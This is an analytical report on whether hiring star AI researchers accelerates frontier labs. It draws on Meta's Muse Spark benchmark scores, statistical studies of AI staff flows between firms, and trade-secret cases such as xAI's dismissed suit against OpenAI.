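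The new group's first model, Muse Spark, came out on April 8, 2026. Bloomberg's *Meta Debuts First AI Model From New Superintelligence Group* (2026) describes it as Meta's first model since Zuckerberg began his multibillion-dollar overhaul. The testing company Artificial Analysis gave it 52 points on its index, fourth among the models it had tested, behind one each from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. According to Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark* (2026), Llama 4 Maverick had scored 18 and Llama 4 Scout had scored 13.

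An increase of 34 points in a year is hard to interpret without estimating how far Meta was behind the leader. Meta had promoted Maverick as better than GPT-4o, released in May 2024. If Maverick's true ability was between that of GPT-4o and that of o1-mini, released in September 2024, Meta was seven to eleven months behind when it released Llama 4. Muse Spark scored below Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in early February 2026, so Meta was still at least two months behind in April 2026. Meta therefore gained at most about nine months on the leader, and possibly much less.

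Other labs caught up in the same period. On the scores from Ho and colleagues, Anthropic was five to six months behind in May 2025, and by July 2026 it had the highest-scoring model on the Artificial Analysis index. Anthropic is a poor control because it also recruited heavily, but its record shows that a lab could gain five months or more in about a year without an overhaul like Meta's.

Meta then released new versions quickly. The scores below are the ones that Artificial Analysis published at the time in *Muse Spark 1.1* (2026), *Muse Spark 1.2* (2026) and *Muse Spark 1.3* (2026), using the versions that were generally available:

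| 2026 | Meta's model | Score | Leading model | Score | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July | Muse Spark 1.1 | 51 | Claude Fable 5 | 60 | 9 |
| August | Muse Spark 1.2 | 54 | Claude Opus 5 | 61 | 7 |
| September | Muse Spark 1.3 | 61 | Claude Fable 5.1 | 66 | 5 |

Scores in different rows are not strictly comparable, because the testers revise their index. By July they had lowered the first Muse Spark's score from 52 to 43. Comparing its original score with the 51 for Muse Spark 1.1 would suggest that Meta's models had got slightly worse, but on the revised index they had gained 8 points. Artificial Analysis' page *Muse Spark 1.3* uses a later version of the index and lists the strongest variant of that model at 37, although it had scored 62 in September.

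An analyst can compare Meta's gains with those of other labs within one version of the index. On the July index, Meta gained 8 points between April and July. OpenAI's best model scored 51 in April (GPT-5.4) and 59 in July (GPT-5.6 Sol), also a gain of 8 points. A difference-in-differences comparison with OpenAI therefore gives an effect of zero.

The comparison looks much better for Meta two months later. On the September index, Meta's best generally available model scored 61, up from 53 in July. Anthropic's best rose from 62 to 66, while OpenAI's best was still GPT-5.6 Sol. Meta therefore gained 4 points more than Anthropic and 8 more than OpenAI. OpenAI had not released a better model by the beginning of September, and the estimate would have been lower if it had released one in August, so the change since July doesn't mean that the recruits became useful in that time.

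Labs without Meta's recruitment drive also improved quickly. Artificial Analysis' *Four frontier launches in eight days* (2026) counted six labs with a model scoring above 50 in mid-July, up from two in early June. One of the six was Moonshot, whose Kimi K3 scored 57, six points more than Meta's Muse Spark 1.1. SpaceXAI, the successor to xAI, trailed Muse Spark in April but was level with Muse Spark 1.3 in September. It must have gained more than Meta, even though several of xAI's founding researchers, including Igor Babuschkin, had left since the summer of 2025.

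### How much of Meta's improvement came from hiring

The best argument for a large effect is that Meta seems to have been in decline. Llama 4 disappointed even though the company already had enormous numbers of chips and thousands of capable engineers. More spending on the same approach might have produced another weak model. Less than a year after the new group formed, Meta had a model close to the frontier. *Life After Llama*, a DeepLearning.AI article, reports that the model had a redesigned architecture, which suggests the new team did more than finish an old project.

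Muse Spark also generated only 58 million tokens, or fragments of text, in the index's tests, compared with 120 million for GPT-5.4 and 157 million for Claude Opus 4.6. That makes better methods a more likely explanation for its scores than extra computation from longer reasoning during the tests.

The model's strengths also fit the recruits' expertise. Lucas Beyer, Alexander Kolesnikov and Xiaohua Zhai, three of the first reported hires, were known for image recognition research, and Muse Spark was the second-best model that Artificial Analysis had tested on images. It did less well at carrying out long tasks on its own. A general increase in spending would not obviously produce this pattern. Still, Meta had strong image researchers long before 2025, and it has a reason to concentrate on images because it sells camera glasses.

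The main argument against a large effect is that Meta could easily have improved on Maverick by training a reasoning model. Maverick, unlike Muse Spark, did not reason before answering. On the scale from Ho and colleagues, o3 is 0.74 points above GPT-4o, or about 16 months of ordinary frontier progress, and OpenAI achieved most of that gain without lowering pretraining loss. DeepSeek had published a recipe for reasoning models in January 2025. Meta's existing staff would almost certainly have trained one by April 2026, and it would probably also have scored far above Maverick.

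Meta's bigger budget could account for much of the remaining improvement. In the equation for ability, ten times as much training compute adds 0.168 × ln(10), or about 0.39 points, which is more than eight months of progress at the frontier's usual pace. Nobody outside Meta knows whether Muse Spark used ten times as much compute as Maverick or about the same amount. *Meta Sparks A Price War*, another article from DeepLearning.AI, lists the size, architecture, training data and methods of Muse Spark 1.1 as undisclosed.

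Meta's development was not suspiciously fast, given that it had nine months, a published method for building reasoning models and one of the largest computing budgets in the world. Courts sometimes treat suspiciously fast development as a sign of copying.

The recruits' effect could therefore be anywhere from zero to about nine months, if Meta would otherwise have stayed as far behind as it was with Llama 4. It could be larger if Meta would have fallen further behind. An effect near the middle of that range seems more likely than either extreme, because reasoning and extra compute would have closed part of the gap without the recruits, but Llama 4 suggests that Meta had trouble using its resources well. A formal test can't settle the question, because the p-value would be 1/6 even if Meta gained more on the leader than any of five other labs did.

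Later releases are unlikely to narrow the range. Meta announced its next series on October 12, 2026, in *Muse Wonder* (2026), and described its performance on personal and professional tasks as state of the art. By then, the first recruits had arrived more than a year earlier, and Meta could also learn from several generations of rivals' models. Knowing how much compute was used for Maverick and Muse Spark would help more, as would knowing whether Meta's existing staff were already working on a reasoning model in June 2025. If they were, and the work was going well, the recruits probably saved the company much less time than its rise from 18 points to 52 suggests.

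## Statistical studies of AI staff moves across thousands of firms

There are too few frontier labs to learn much about any one hire from release dates. Several groups of researchers have instead used job histories from online professional profiles to study AI staff at thousands of companies. With that many companies, a study can detect quite small effects. But most of the companies don't train frontier models, and the studies measure a company's value or sales rather than the quality of its models.

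### A company's place in the flow of staff

*Understanding Interfirm AI Talent Flow Networks through Online Professional Profiles* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) starts with about 535 million job records from the data company Revelio Labs and traces how AI workers moved between publicly listed companies in the United States, Europe and Southeast Asia from 2010 to 2022. The paper examines whether the source of a company's AI recruits matters, beyond the number of AI workers it has.

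They measured each company's position with PageRank, a method that Google's founders developed for ranking web pages. A web page ranks highly if other highly ranked pages link to it. Similarly, a company ranks highly here if it hires from companies that rank highly themselves. The score of company i in a given year is

PR(i) = 0.15 / N + 0.85 × Σ PR(j) × w(j, i) / s(j),

where N is the number of companies, w(j, i) is the number of AI workers who moved from company j to company i, and s(j) is the number who left company j for any company in the network. The sum runs over all the companies that i hired from.

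Suppose ten AI workers leave a company with a score of 0.02, and four of them join the same new employer. That adds 0.85 × 0.02 × 4/10 = 0.0068 to the new employer's score. If the old company's score had been 0.001, the same four people would have added only 0.00034.

PageRank is a better measure of a company's popularity with workers than of the know-how they bring. The formula divides by the number of AI workers who left a rival that year, so hiring the only one who left raises a company's score as much as hiring all 40 would if 40 had left. In the United States, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Apple led the 2022 ranking, but JPMorgan Chase, Walmart and General Motors were also in the top ten.

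### Higher company value but no clear rise in earnings

Li and colleagues then compared each company with itself in other years, adjusting for its assets, cash and numbers of AI and other staff. When a company's PageRank (on a logarithmic scale) was one standard deviation higher, its enterprise value was about 2.3% higher the following year (0.023 log points, standard error 0.007). Enterprise value is roughly the price of buying the whole company, including its debts. The estimate comes from 3,329 companies and is unlikely to be due to chance. The association with earnings was weaker, at 0.013 log points, and could more easily be due to chance (P = 0.078).

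Two results suggest that the 2.3% isn't simply an effect of hiring. When Li and colleagues also adjusted for the company's earlier value, which they could do for a smaller sample, the estimate fell from 0.017 to 0.012 and was no longer significant at the usual 5% level. Their main calculation also associates more AI employees with a lower company value, holding other factors constant. This association and the 2.3% probably both partly reflect other differences between good and bad years. If both were purely causal, a company could raise its value by recruiting from prestigious employers while shrinking its AI workforce, which is less plausible.

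They also ran an event study of companies whose rank rose at least 11 percentile points above their best in the previous three years, pairing each with a similar company that had no such jump. Across 136 of these events, enterprise value afterwards was on average 0.100 log points higher, or about 10.5%, relative to the paired company (P = 0.036). The 95% confidence interval runs from less than 1% to about 21%.

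Revenue also rose, but there was no clear effect on earnings. The earnings estimate of 0.093 log points was nearly as large as the estimate for value, but so uncertain that the true effect could be anywhere from a fall of about 5% to a rise of 26%.

The values of the two groups did not diverge before the jump. This is less reassuring than it would normally be, because Li and colleagues chose the pairs partly for having similar changes in value over the preceding two years.

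The effect is also suspiciously large. The jumps raised companies' positions by about 0.45 standard deviations on average. At the rate from the year-by-year comparison, that should add about 0.010 log points of value (0.45 × 0.023), a tenth of the event study's estimate. The companies that jumped also expanded their AI workforces and, where they reported it, their research spending, so the event study probably measures the value of a general expansion.

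Li and colleagues warn that improving business prospects may attract both staff and investors, so a company could rise in the network and gain value even if the recruits contributed nothing.

### Whether the recruits' old employer matters

Other researchers have tried to measure the know-how available to a company through its recruits, an approach that comes from research on ordinary information technology (IT). Tambe and Hitt (2014), in *Job Hopping, Information Technology Spillovers, and Productivity Growth*, estimated that companies benefit from the IT investments of the companies they hire IT workers from. Over two decades, these spillovers contributed 20–30% as much to productivity growth as companies' own IT investments did.

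Wang, Feng and Sun (2025), in *AI Spillover is Different*, adapted the method to AI workers at 3,502 US public companies between 2010 and 2023. They calculated an "AI pool" for each company:

AI pool = Σ pᵢ × (AI workers at source i / all workers at source i),

where pᵢ is the share of the company's AI recruits over the past five years who came from source i. If three of a company's four AI recruits came from a firm where 2% of staff work on AI, and the fourth came from one where 10% do, its AI pool is 0.75 × 2% + 0.25 × 10% = 4%. The pool is an average, so a company that hired 400 people in the same proportions would also have a pool of 4%.

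Wang and colleagues then estimated how sales vary with the AI pool among companies with the same capital, materials and labour. The coefficient was 0.005, which they describe as a productivity contribution of about 0.5%. Both quantities are on logarithmic scales, so a company with twice the AI pool sells about 0.35% more, and one with ten times the pool sells about 1.2% more. The estimate partly compares companies that recruit AI workers with companies that don't, because 1,313 of the companies never hired an AI worker from another firm in those years.

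The coefficient also lost its statistical significance once Wang and colleagues accounted for how the recruits' old employers were organised. It fell to 0.002 when they added a measure of how much those employers experimented with prototypes and product tests, and to −0.002 when they added a measure of how flat the employers' hierarchies were. They conclude that AI workers bring more useful knowledge from flat, experimental companies, where they have handled a wider range of problems. If so, a recruit's value depends on more than how much AI work the old employer did.

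Their measure of flatness is a weak basis for that conclusion. They divide the number of employees by the number of management levels, and they count at most 12 levels. A company with 100,000 employees and 12 levels scores 8,333, while a startup with 50 employees and 5 levels scores 10. The larger company counts as far flatter, so the result may only mean that recruits from large companies are more useful, or that successful companies find it easier to recruit from large ones.

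### The claim that AI spillovers are larger than those of ordinary IT

Wang and colleagues also claim that AI spillovers are two to three times as large as those of ordinary IT, after accounting for the size of the workforce. The raw figures point the other way, since the AI contribution is about 0.5% and earlier studies put the IT contribution at 2–3%. The claim depends on dividing each figure by the share of workers in that field, which is about 0.2% for AI and 2% for IT:

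AI: 0.5 / 0.2 = 2.5

IT: 2 / 2 = 1 to 3 / 2 = 1.5

The ratio is therefore between 1.7 and 2.5, a little lower than the claim.

The comparison between AI and IT spillovers changes again when both estimates come from the same data. In a test that also included ordinary IT recruits, the coefficients were 0.002 for AI and 0.005 for IT, so the AI spillover is less than half the size of the IT one before the division and four times as large after it.

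Dividing by the workforce share makes the effect of any small group look large. It estimates what would happen if the share of such workers at the source companies rose by a fixed amount, such as one percentage point. That would raise the IT share from 2% to 3%, but the AI share from 0.2% to 1.2%, a sixfold increase that few of the companies in the data could have experienced. The result also depends on how researchers define an AI worker. If their definition missed half of the AI workers, the true share would be 0.4% and the apparent advantage of AI would be half as large.

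A more basic problem is that Wang and colleagues compared companies with others in the same broad industry, whereas Li and colleagues compared each company with itself over time. Wang and colleagues made comparisons within industries because companies tend to hire from the same sources every year, which leaves little change to study within one company. But a well-managed company may both sell more and attract recruits from the best AI employers, so this method would attribute some of the sales due to good management to the recruits.

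They tried to deal with this by using two instruments, which are factors that should affect a company's sales only through its hiring. One was how strictly courts enforce noncompete agreements in the states its recruits came from, though a company that recruits in California may differ in many ways from one that recruits in Florida. The other was the average AI pool of the companies it hired from. This is valid only if nothing else, such as a boom in their shared line of business, affects both those companies' recruiting and the hiring company's sales. The estimates for the AI pool were 0.007 and 0.008, slightly higher than the original 0.005, but they are reliable only if these assumptions hold.

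### Using chance to study hiring

A study would not need such assumptions if chance decided who got hired. Miserocchi, Noray and Wu (2026), in *The Race between Academia and Industry for AI Researchers*, found something close to this in the acceptance decisions of the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), one of the top AI conferences. ICLR publishes the reviews of all submitted papers, including rejected ones. Papers with middling reviews could be either accepted or rejected. According to Miserocchi and colleagues, a 2014 experiment at NeurIPS, a similar conference, found that a second set of reviewers would have rejected 60% of the accepted papers.

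The sample included 5,826 authors whose first ICLR submission was accepted and 11,963 whose first was rejected, none of whom worked for a large technology company the year before. Acceptance raised the chance of moving to one of six large technology companies by 4.4 percentage points. The effect was largest for students and postdoctoral researchers, at 5.7 points.

Acceptance isn't a true lottery, because a paper's chances rise with its average rating. The rise is smooth, so there is no cutoff at which otherwise identical papers receive different decisions. Miserocchi and colleagues instead gave more weight to rejected authors who resembled the accepted ones in their reviews, age and career so far. Without this weighting, the effect was only 2.4 points. Even with it, the accepted papers had slightly higher average ratings (6.5 against 6.2 out of 10), so better papers may explain some of the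 effect.

Chance differences in paper acceptance could in principle also show how hires affect a lab's progress, but acceptance changes too few careers for this to work. If one lab's favourite candidates happened to get their papers accepted and another's did not, the first lab would hire more of them, and any later difference in progress would be partly due to those hires. However, acceptance raises a candidate's chance of being hired by any of the six companies by only 4.4 percentage points, so it takes about 23 acceptances to produce one extra hire across all six.

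Suppose a lab is interested in 100 authors whose papers each have a 50% chance of acceptance, and that all the extra hires resulting from acceptances go to this lab. The number of acceptances would have a standard deviation of 5. If five more papers than expected were accepted, the lab would gain 5 × 0.044 ≈ 0.2 extra hires, at 0.044 per acceptance. That is too few to have a reliably detectable effect on the lab's models, and anyone hired would most likely be a recent student with no secrets from a rival lab.

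Miserocchi and colleagues tracked researchers' careers and publications, not the companies' progress. Their results are a reason for caution about judging recruits by their later work. Researchers who went to the large companies were already publishing more and more AI papers before they moved, so a recruit who does excellent work at a new lab may just be continuing to improve. Five years after the move, these researchers published about 46% fewer AI papers relative to people who took tenure-track university jobs, but they had become relatively more likely to produce highly cited ones. Measuring the benefit of a hire by papers could therefore lead to opposite conclusions, depending on whether one counts all papers or only the highly cited ones.

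In *The Role of Workers in Knowledge Diffusion Across Firms*, Akerman and Holzheu (2025) used changes in international trade as chance events affecting whole companies to study how job moves by workers of all kinds affect productivity in Sweden. They attribute more than 44% of the growth in average company productivity to these moves.

An AI version would need events that push researchers out of one lab for reasons unrelated to the prospects of the lab they join next. Meta's job cuts in October 2025 come close, but the researchers who were laid off could still choose to join whichever lab was doing best. They were also not the people Meta most wanted to keep, so their effect on a new employer may be smaller than a star researcher's.

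### Why company value is a poor measure of model ability

Even a proven effect on company value would be hard to convert into months of acceleration. Alphabet's value depends on advertising, cloud computing and much else besides Gemini. For a company worth $3 trillion, a 2.3% gain is $69 billion, but the company could gain that much whether its next model was several months ahead of schedule or its models hadn't improved at all. A lab can also release a much better model and lose value, for instance because the model was too expensive to train or a rival cut its prices.

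Using market value as the measure also risks circular reasoning. If investors believe that star researchers speed up their new employers, they will pay more for a company's shares as soon as it announces a hire. The rise in value would then reflect the belief that the study was meant to test. The results for earnings, which don't have this problem, are unclear.

Wang and colleagues used sales as their outcome. Sales depend less on investors' beliefs but are just as indirect a measure of model ability, because a company with a good sales team can earn more from a worse model.

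### Why the results don't carry over to frontier labs

The people in these studies are mostly not frontier researchers. Li and colleagues counted a job as AI-related if its title or description contained any of 213 terms, including "semiconductor", "fraud detection" and "virtual reality". A bank analyst who builds fraud filters therefore counts the same as a co-inventor of the transformer. Many researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic have the title "member of technical staff", and a job listed with only that title would not count as AI-related.

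The data also leave out the most relevant companies and years. OpenAI and Anthropic were private throughout both study periods, so neither study could measure what they gained from hiring. Li and colleagues excluded private companies, so their network does not show a researcher's move from Google to OpenAI. Wang and colleagues included private companies as sources of recruits. Li and colleagues' data end in 2022, around the launch of ChatGPT, and Wang and colleagues' data end in 2023, well before Meta's recruitment drive. Li and colleagues could not simply add later years, because job-change records become less complete after 2022.

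An average over thousands of companies would also hide even an enormous effect at a few of them. Suppose that five of the 3,329 companies were frontier developers and that all companies counted equally. To raise the average effect by two standard errors, or 0.014 log points, the effect at those five would have to be larger than elsewhere by

0.014 × 3,329 / 5 ≈ 9.3 log points,

which means multiplying their value roughly 11,000 times. Any realistic effect at those companies would go unnoticed. Li and colleagues' own checks point the same way. When they left out the companies with exceptionally high PageRank scores, the estimate barely changed, from 0.023 to 0.024.

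The recruits vary just as much. Akcigit and colleagues found that the top 1% of publishing scientists in industry earn $1.5 million a year more than comparable academics, and that this gap has grown fivefold since 2001. Employers evidently believe that a few people are worth far more than the rest, but an estimate for the typical AI worker can't show whether they are right.

Researchers could use the same job records with a better outcome measure, such as the ability scores that Ho and colleagues calculated. But only companies that train general-purpose models have such scores, and few of those are near the frontier. A study of how hires affect the leading labs would again compare about six companies.

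## What courts accept as proof that a hire's knowledge was used

A court can examine one company in detail, which is useful because statistical studies can't reveal much about a group of only six. In a trade-secret lawsuit, a judge can order a company to hand over its messages, design documents and code history, and can make its employees answer questions under oath. An investigator would need the same records to work out how much time a recruit saved. Courts also have to decide whether information passed from one company to another, which outsiders can usually only guess at.

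Motorola's lawsuit against Hytera, a rival maker of two-way radios, gives an idea of how much a court can find out. Hytera, a Chinese company, had struggled for years to develop digital radios when it hired three Motorola engineers in 2008. Before they left Motorola, the engineers had downloaded source code and thousands of technical documents. In 2020 a jury awarded Motorola $764.6 million, which the trial judge later reduced. A US appeals court upheld most of the judgment in 2024 and described the radios that Hytera had built with the stolen material as functionally indistinguishable from Motorola's. No lawsuit between frontier labs is known to have produced findings like these.

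### Why courts ask a different question

Under the main federal trade secret law, the Defend Trade Secrets Act, a company that sues must show that it owned a trade secret, meaning valuable confidential information, that it took reasonable steps to protect the secret, and that the defendant acquired it improperly or disclosed or used it without permission. The company doesn't have to show that the secret sped up the defendant's work.

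A lab can break the law without saving any time, as when it copies a rival's code but never gets it to work on its own chips. A lawful hire can also speed up a lab as much as an unlawful one, because employees may legally take their general skills and judgement to a new job, and these could help the lab more than any copied file.

Courts in California, where OpenAI and Anthropic are based, reject the argument that a former employee in a similar new job is bound to use the old employer's secrets. They reject it because it would turn an ordinary employment contract into a noncompete agreement, which the state does not allow. Sarah Tishler, a trade-secret lawyer whose articles on the AI cases include Beck Reed Riden's *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation*, explains that courts in many other places accept this argument, which is called inevitable disclosure.

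A researcher who remembers that an idea failed at the old lab will probably avoid it at the new one, so something like inevitable disclosure is quite likely to happen in AI research. But California courts don't hold the new employer liable for it without evidence of actual acquisition, disclosure or use.

Lawsuits also give a skewed picture of what recruits bring. A former employer can find a record of copied files but not of a remembered method, so the people who end up in court are mostly those accused of copying something. They may not be the ones who helped their new employers most.

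### The case against OpenAI

The most prominent dispute between frontier labs began in the summer of 2025, when eight engineers and executives left xAI in quick succession. Nearly all of them went to OpenAI, according to Courthouse News Service's *OpenAI fends off xAi's claims of trade secret theft* (2026). In August, xAI sued one of the eight, the engineer Xuechen Li, and in September it sued OpenAI.

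xAI accused Li of uploading its entire source code to a personal cloud account. By its account, he did so the day after an OpenAI recruiter sent him a link to a cloud storage location. It accused a second engineer, Jimmy Fraiture, of copying source code from his work laptop to a personal device after he had accepted a job at OpenAI. Both men had exchanged encrypted messages with the same recruiter. xAI argued that OpenAI had encouraged them to steal, and pointed to the large pay packages that it had offered them.

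The claims about the other six were weaker. Two had admitted to keeping work chats on their personal devices. One had tried and failed to open an internal xAI document about data centers after starting at OpenAI. xAI did not accuse two others of taking anything.

In its *Motion to Dismiss, or in the Alternative, to Strike* (2025), OpenAI replied that the recruiter's link led to paperwork about pay and benefits, and that xAI had never alleged that Li sent the code to OpenAI. Li could not have used the code there either, because OpenAI withdrew his job offer and he never started. xAI itself believed that Fraiture had deleted the files during garden leave, before his first day at OpenAI on September 2. OpenAI also pointed out that xAI had offered both engineers millions of dollars to stay, so high pay was hardly evidence that OpenAI was rewarding theft.

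xAI revised its complaint in October. According to Tishler, it now alleged that OpenAI had used xAI's methods to make its own training more efficient and to develop its models faster. This was a claim of acceleration, but Judge Rita Lin found no facts behind the claim that OpenAI had used xAI's secrets at all. In February 2026 she dismissed the case and gave xAI three weeks to try again. She wrote that allegations about "the conduct of OpenAI itself" were "notably absent", as quoted in Daily Journal's *xAI's lawsuit against OpenAI dismissed with leave to amend* (2026).

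xAI's lawyers had argued that they couldn't have evidence of what OpenAI did until it handed over its records. Companies normally have to do this only in discovery, the stage of a lawsuit in which each side can demand documents and testimony from the other. Lin did not accept that as a reason to let the case continue. In March she also refused to pause it for six months while xAI investigated. xAI should have looked into the facts before it sued, she ruled, according to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Denied Pause to Investigate in Tossed Suit Against OpenAI* (2026).

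The last version of the complaint, filed that month, focused on a presentation that Li had allegedly given while OpenAI was recruiting him. xAI claimed that OpenAI wanted secrets related to Grok 4, released in July 2025, because OpenAI was "lagging" in reinforcement learning and other post-training techniques that Li understood. xAI also claimed that OpenAI knew its next ChatGPT update could not compete on complex reasoning. Lin dismissed the case for good on June 15, 2026 (Claims Journal, *Judge Dismisses Musk's xAI Trade Secret Lawsuit Against OpenAI*, 2026). She reasoned that companies routinely ask candidates about their past work, so it didn't follow that OpenAI had pushed Li to reveal anything confidential.

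### What the "lagging" claim is worth

xAI claimed that OpenAI was behind in reinforcement learning to explain why OpenAI would want xAI's secrets. If the claim is true, someone who knew xAI's methods could have saved OpenAI a lot of time, but a motive is not evidence that OpenAI got the secrets or that they helped.

The claim is hard to assess. OpenAI had announced the first prominent reasoning model ten months before Grok 4, so it was not obviously behind. OpenAI could still have lost its lead in some techniques, especially since xAI had used an unusually large amount of computing power to train Grok 4 with reinforcement learning. xAI also had a reason to describe its rival as desperate.

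xAI's original complaint dated the presentation to July 13, 2025, though OpenAI denies that it took place. OpenAI released GPT-5 on August 7, just 25 days later. In that time, it could just about have applied a tip about post-training, but almost certainly not a new training method. It had more time to apply what it learned to later models.

Lin dismissed the case before anyone examined evidence that OpenAI had used the hires' knowledge. On a motion to dismiss, a judge assumes that the facts in the complaint are true and decides whether they would amount to a violation, so she doesn't check experiment logs or compare code. Lin would have reached the same decision whether the recruits from xAI had lawfully saved OpenAI three months or no time, so the dismissal isn't evidence of whether they sped up OpenAI.

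An appeals court could still revive the case, though that would only give xAI the chance to look for evidence. In an August brief to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, xAI argued that Lin's decision "sets an impossibly high bar" for such claims, according to MLex's *xAI asks US appeals court to reverse dismissal of trade secret case* (2026). OpenAI wants xAI to pay more than $1 million of its legal costs, arguing that xAI sued in bad faith (The Next Web's *OpenAI wants its legal fees from xAI, while Apple comes for OpenAI*).

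### The separate case against Li

xAI has had more success against Li himself. It alleges that he confessed in meetings on August 14 and 15, 2025, and in a handwritten note, according to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Researcher Stole Trade Secrets to Take To OpenAI, Suit Says* (2025). Li denies wrongdoing. The FBI searched his home, car and hotel room the day before xAI sued him, and his lawyers said that he was the subject of a criminal investigation.

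A court can order far more access to evidence than any outside researcher studying AI hires has. In this case, Lin signed the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Temporary Restraining Order* (2025) on September 2. It required Li to surrender his devices and online accounts for up to 14 days so that experts could search them, to list every place where he had stored xAI's information, and to testify within ten days.

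Li objected that his answers could incriminate him. A week later Lin ruled that Li had to appear but could refuse to answer particular questions under the Fifth Amendment, so the person who knows most about what left xAI may never explain it in court.

The order also barred Li from working on generative AI at OpenAI or any other competitor until xAI had confirmed that its files were deleted. Tishler points out that this weakened xAI's later case, because OpenAI can't have benefited from the work of someone who never started. Effective early court orders also prevent the acceleration that an investigator would want to measure.

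xAI's suit against Li was still pending when Lin dismissed the case against OpenAI in June 2026. If xAI wins, it will have established that Li took its secrets, but a judgment against him would not establish that they reached OpenAI, let alone that they saved it any time.

### Development that is too fast

Companies rarely have direct evidence that a competitor used their secrets, so courts accept some indirect evidence. Copying alone is usually not enough to show use. In *Alert Enterprise v. Rana* (2023), a company alleged that a former employee had downloaded thousands of files, erased the evidence and returned nothing before joining a competitor. The judge still dismissed the claim against the competitor because the company had not plausibly alleged that the employee used the files in the new job.

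Evidence that a competitor developed a product too quickly to have done so alone can persuade a court. In *WeRide v. Huang* (2019), a self-driving car company accused its former chief executive and its former head of hardware of copying its code and founding a competitor, AllRide. Ten weeks after one of them left, AllRide publicly demonstrated advanced driving abilities. An expert for WeRide testified that nobody could have developed these independently in that time.

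The court also considered that AllRide's cars had a radar unit at the front center of the roof, as WeRide's did, while most competitors put theirs on the bumper or the mirror. WeRide's expert explained that the company's code would be useful only with the radar in that position. The judge found the evidence strong enough for a preliminary injunction, which restricts a defendant while a case continues. He later ruled against AllRide as a penalty for destroying evidence, so no trial tested the argument about the ten weeks.

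The argument worked partly because AllRide was new. It had no earlier research, so the court knew roughly when development had started. A frontier lab has been training models for years, and outsiders don't know when it began a particular project. It would also be hard for an expert to testify that a lab needed a recruit from the o1 team to build a reasoning model, because DeepSeek and Moonshot built theirs within about four months of o1 without any known hire from that team.

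This kind of evidence also misses large effects. Suppose a lab working alone would need between 6 and 18 months to develop some method, depending on its staff and luck. One lab would have taken 15 months, but a recruit helps it finish in 8. Although the recruit saved 7 months, no expert could say that a lab working alone couldn't have finished in 8, because that is within the normal range. Only a lab that finished in less than 6 months would look suspicious.

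A fast launch can still help a company get its case past the first stage. In July 2025, Lin allowed the logistics company Flexport to continue its suit against the startup Freightmate. Flexport alleged that a former employee kept its files, that Freightmate launched products at "incredible" speed, and that one of those products worked much like the stolen code. OpenAI contrasted these claims with xAI's, which included no similar claim about a product. xAI would have had a better case if it had pointed to an OpenAI model that improved suspiciously soon after Fraiture arrived, though the link would have been hard to prove because all the leading labs were improving so fast.

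### Identical bugs

Courts also accept shared errors as evidence of copying. In *Autodesk v. ZWCAD* (2015), Autodesk, which makes design software, alleged that a competitor's programs had the same oddities and bugs as its own, and argued that these could only have come from large-scale copying of its code. The judge allowed the claim to proceed.

Autodesk could find the bugs by using its competitor's software. But someone using ChatGPT or Claude sees only the model's answers, not the program that trained it. A mistake in the training code may make the model slightly worse without leaving any recognisable sign in its answers. If two models do make the same odd errors, the cause may be distillation rather than a recruit's knowledge.

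A neutral expert with access to both labs' code could look for shared bugs, which would be a good way to detect copied files. It would not detect remembered ideas, because a researcher who rebuilds a training system from memory writes new code with new bugs. Rebuilding it this way may save the new employer as many months as copying the files would.

### Sudden ability in a new field

Courts have also been suspicious of companies that suddenly succeed at something they had never done before. Tishler describes *Applied Biological Laboratories v. Diomics* (2021), in which the defendant had no experience in the industry before it allegedly obtained the other company's secrets and released a competing product. In *Yeiser Research & Development v. Teknor Apex* (2017), a company that had been unable to make a compact garden hose received another firm's confidential designs and then released a hose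 based on the same concept.

The judges in both cases refused to dismiss the claims. As in *Autodesk*, this means they thought the allegations were plausible, not that anyone had proved them.

Frontier labs all train models to write code, solve maths problems and analyse images, so a recruit usually improves an ability that the new employer already has, as with Meta's image researchers.

Apple's case against OpenAI fits the older cases better than xAI's does. In July 2026, Apple sued OpenAI, its hardware startup io Products and two former Apple employees, alleging that they took Apple's secrets to accelerate OpenAI's entry into consumer hardware, according to Law360's *Apple Sues OpenAI Over Alleged Trade Secret Theft*. The Next Web reports Apple's claim that OpenAI's hardware chief, a former Apple vice-president, told Apple staff to bring designs and prototypes to their job interviews. xAI's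 complaint contained no plausible allegation of similar conduct by OpenAI itself.

OpenAI has an innocent explanation for new hardware skills, though. It paid $6.4 billion for io Products, and more than 400 former Apple employees now work for it, according to Apple. People with decades of experience can design a good device without stolen files. A court that finds theft would still have to separate the value of the files from that of the experience. OpenAI denies any interest in other companies' secrets. In the same case, it has since accused one of its own former employees of taking files to Apple (Law360's *OpenAI Tells Court Ex-Worker Took Confidential Files To Apple*).

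### The black box problem

Tishler argues that misuse is unusually hard to prove in AI because even a model's developers can't fully explain how its abilities emerge from training. She quotes Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, the chief executives of OpenAI and Anthropic, both admitting this. She asks how a plaintiff could show that a particular stolen file produced an ability if the developers themselves can't trace its source.

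This is partly right, because if a lab added a rival's private data to trillions of words of other text, even its own engineers might not be able to tell how the data affected the finished model.

A lab's internal records and ablations can help show where a training method came from and what it was worth, even if nobody can explain why the model gives a particular answer. For training methods, the defendant's control of this evidence is a bigger obstacle than the difficulty of explaining the model.

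Plaintiffs usually get that evidence only in discovery, which they reach only if they can already allege specific facts about what the defendant did. Tishler therefore advises companies, before suing, to hire technical experts to search a rival's products, papers and patents for signs of use. In *3D Systems v. Wynne* (2022), the plaintiff relied partly on patents that the defendant had filed after the alleged theft. Such searches are less promising against frontier labs, which publish little about their best methods and have good reason not to patent them.

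The rule protects companies from expensive searches based on a hunch, and researchers from suspicion every time they change jobs. It also means that courts will seldom examine the cases that matter most here, where a recruit copied nothing but may have sped up the new employer a great deal. When a court compels a lab to hand over its records, it will probably keep the technical details sealed, since they are secrets too. Many cases also settle before a verdict. Waymo, Google's sister company for self-driving cars, obtained a great deal of internal evidence from Uber in a dispute over a former Waymo engineer who had joined Uber, but the two companies settled in February 2018, a few days into the trial.

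### Measuring a head start

Once a court has decided that a company misused a secret, it may have to estimate how much time the company saved, which is close to measuring acceleration. Courts call this advantage a head start. A company that would soon have developed the same product lawfully should lose the benefit of the time it saved, but it shouldn't have to pay for the secret forever. A court can limit damages to the head-start period, or ban the company from using the secret for about that long.

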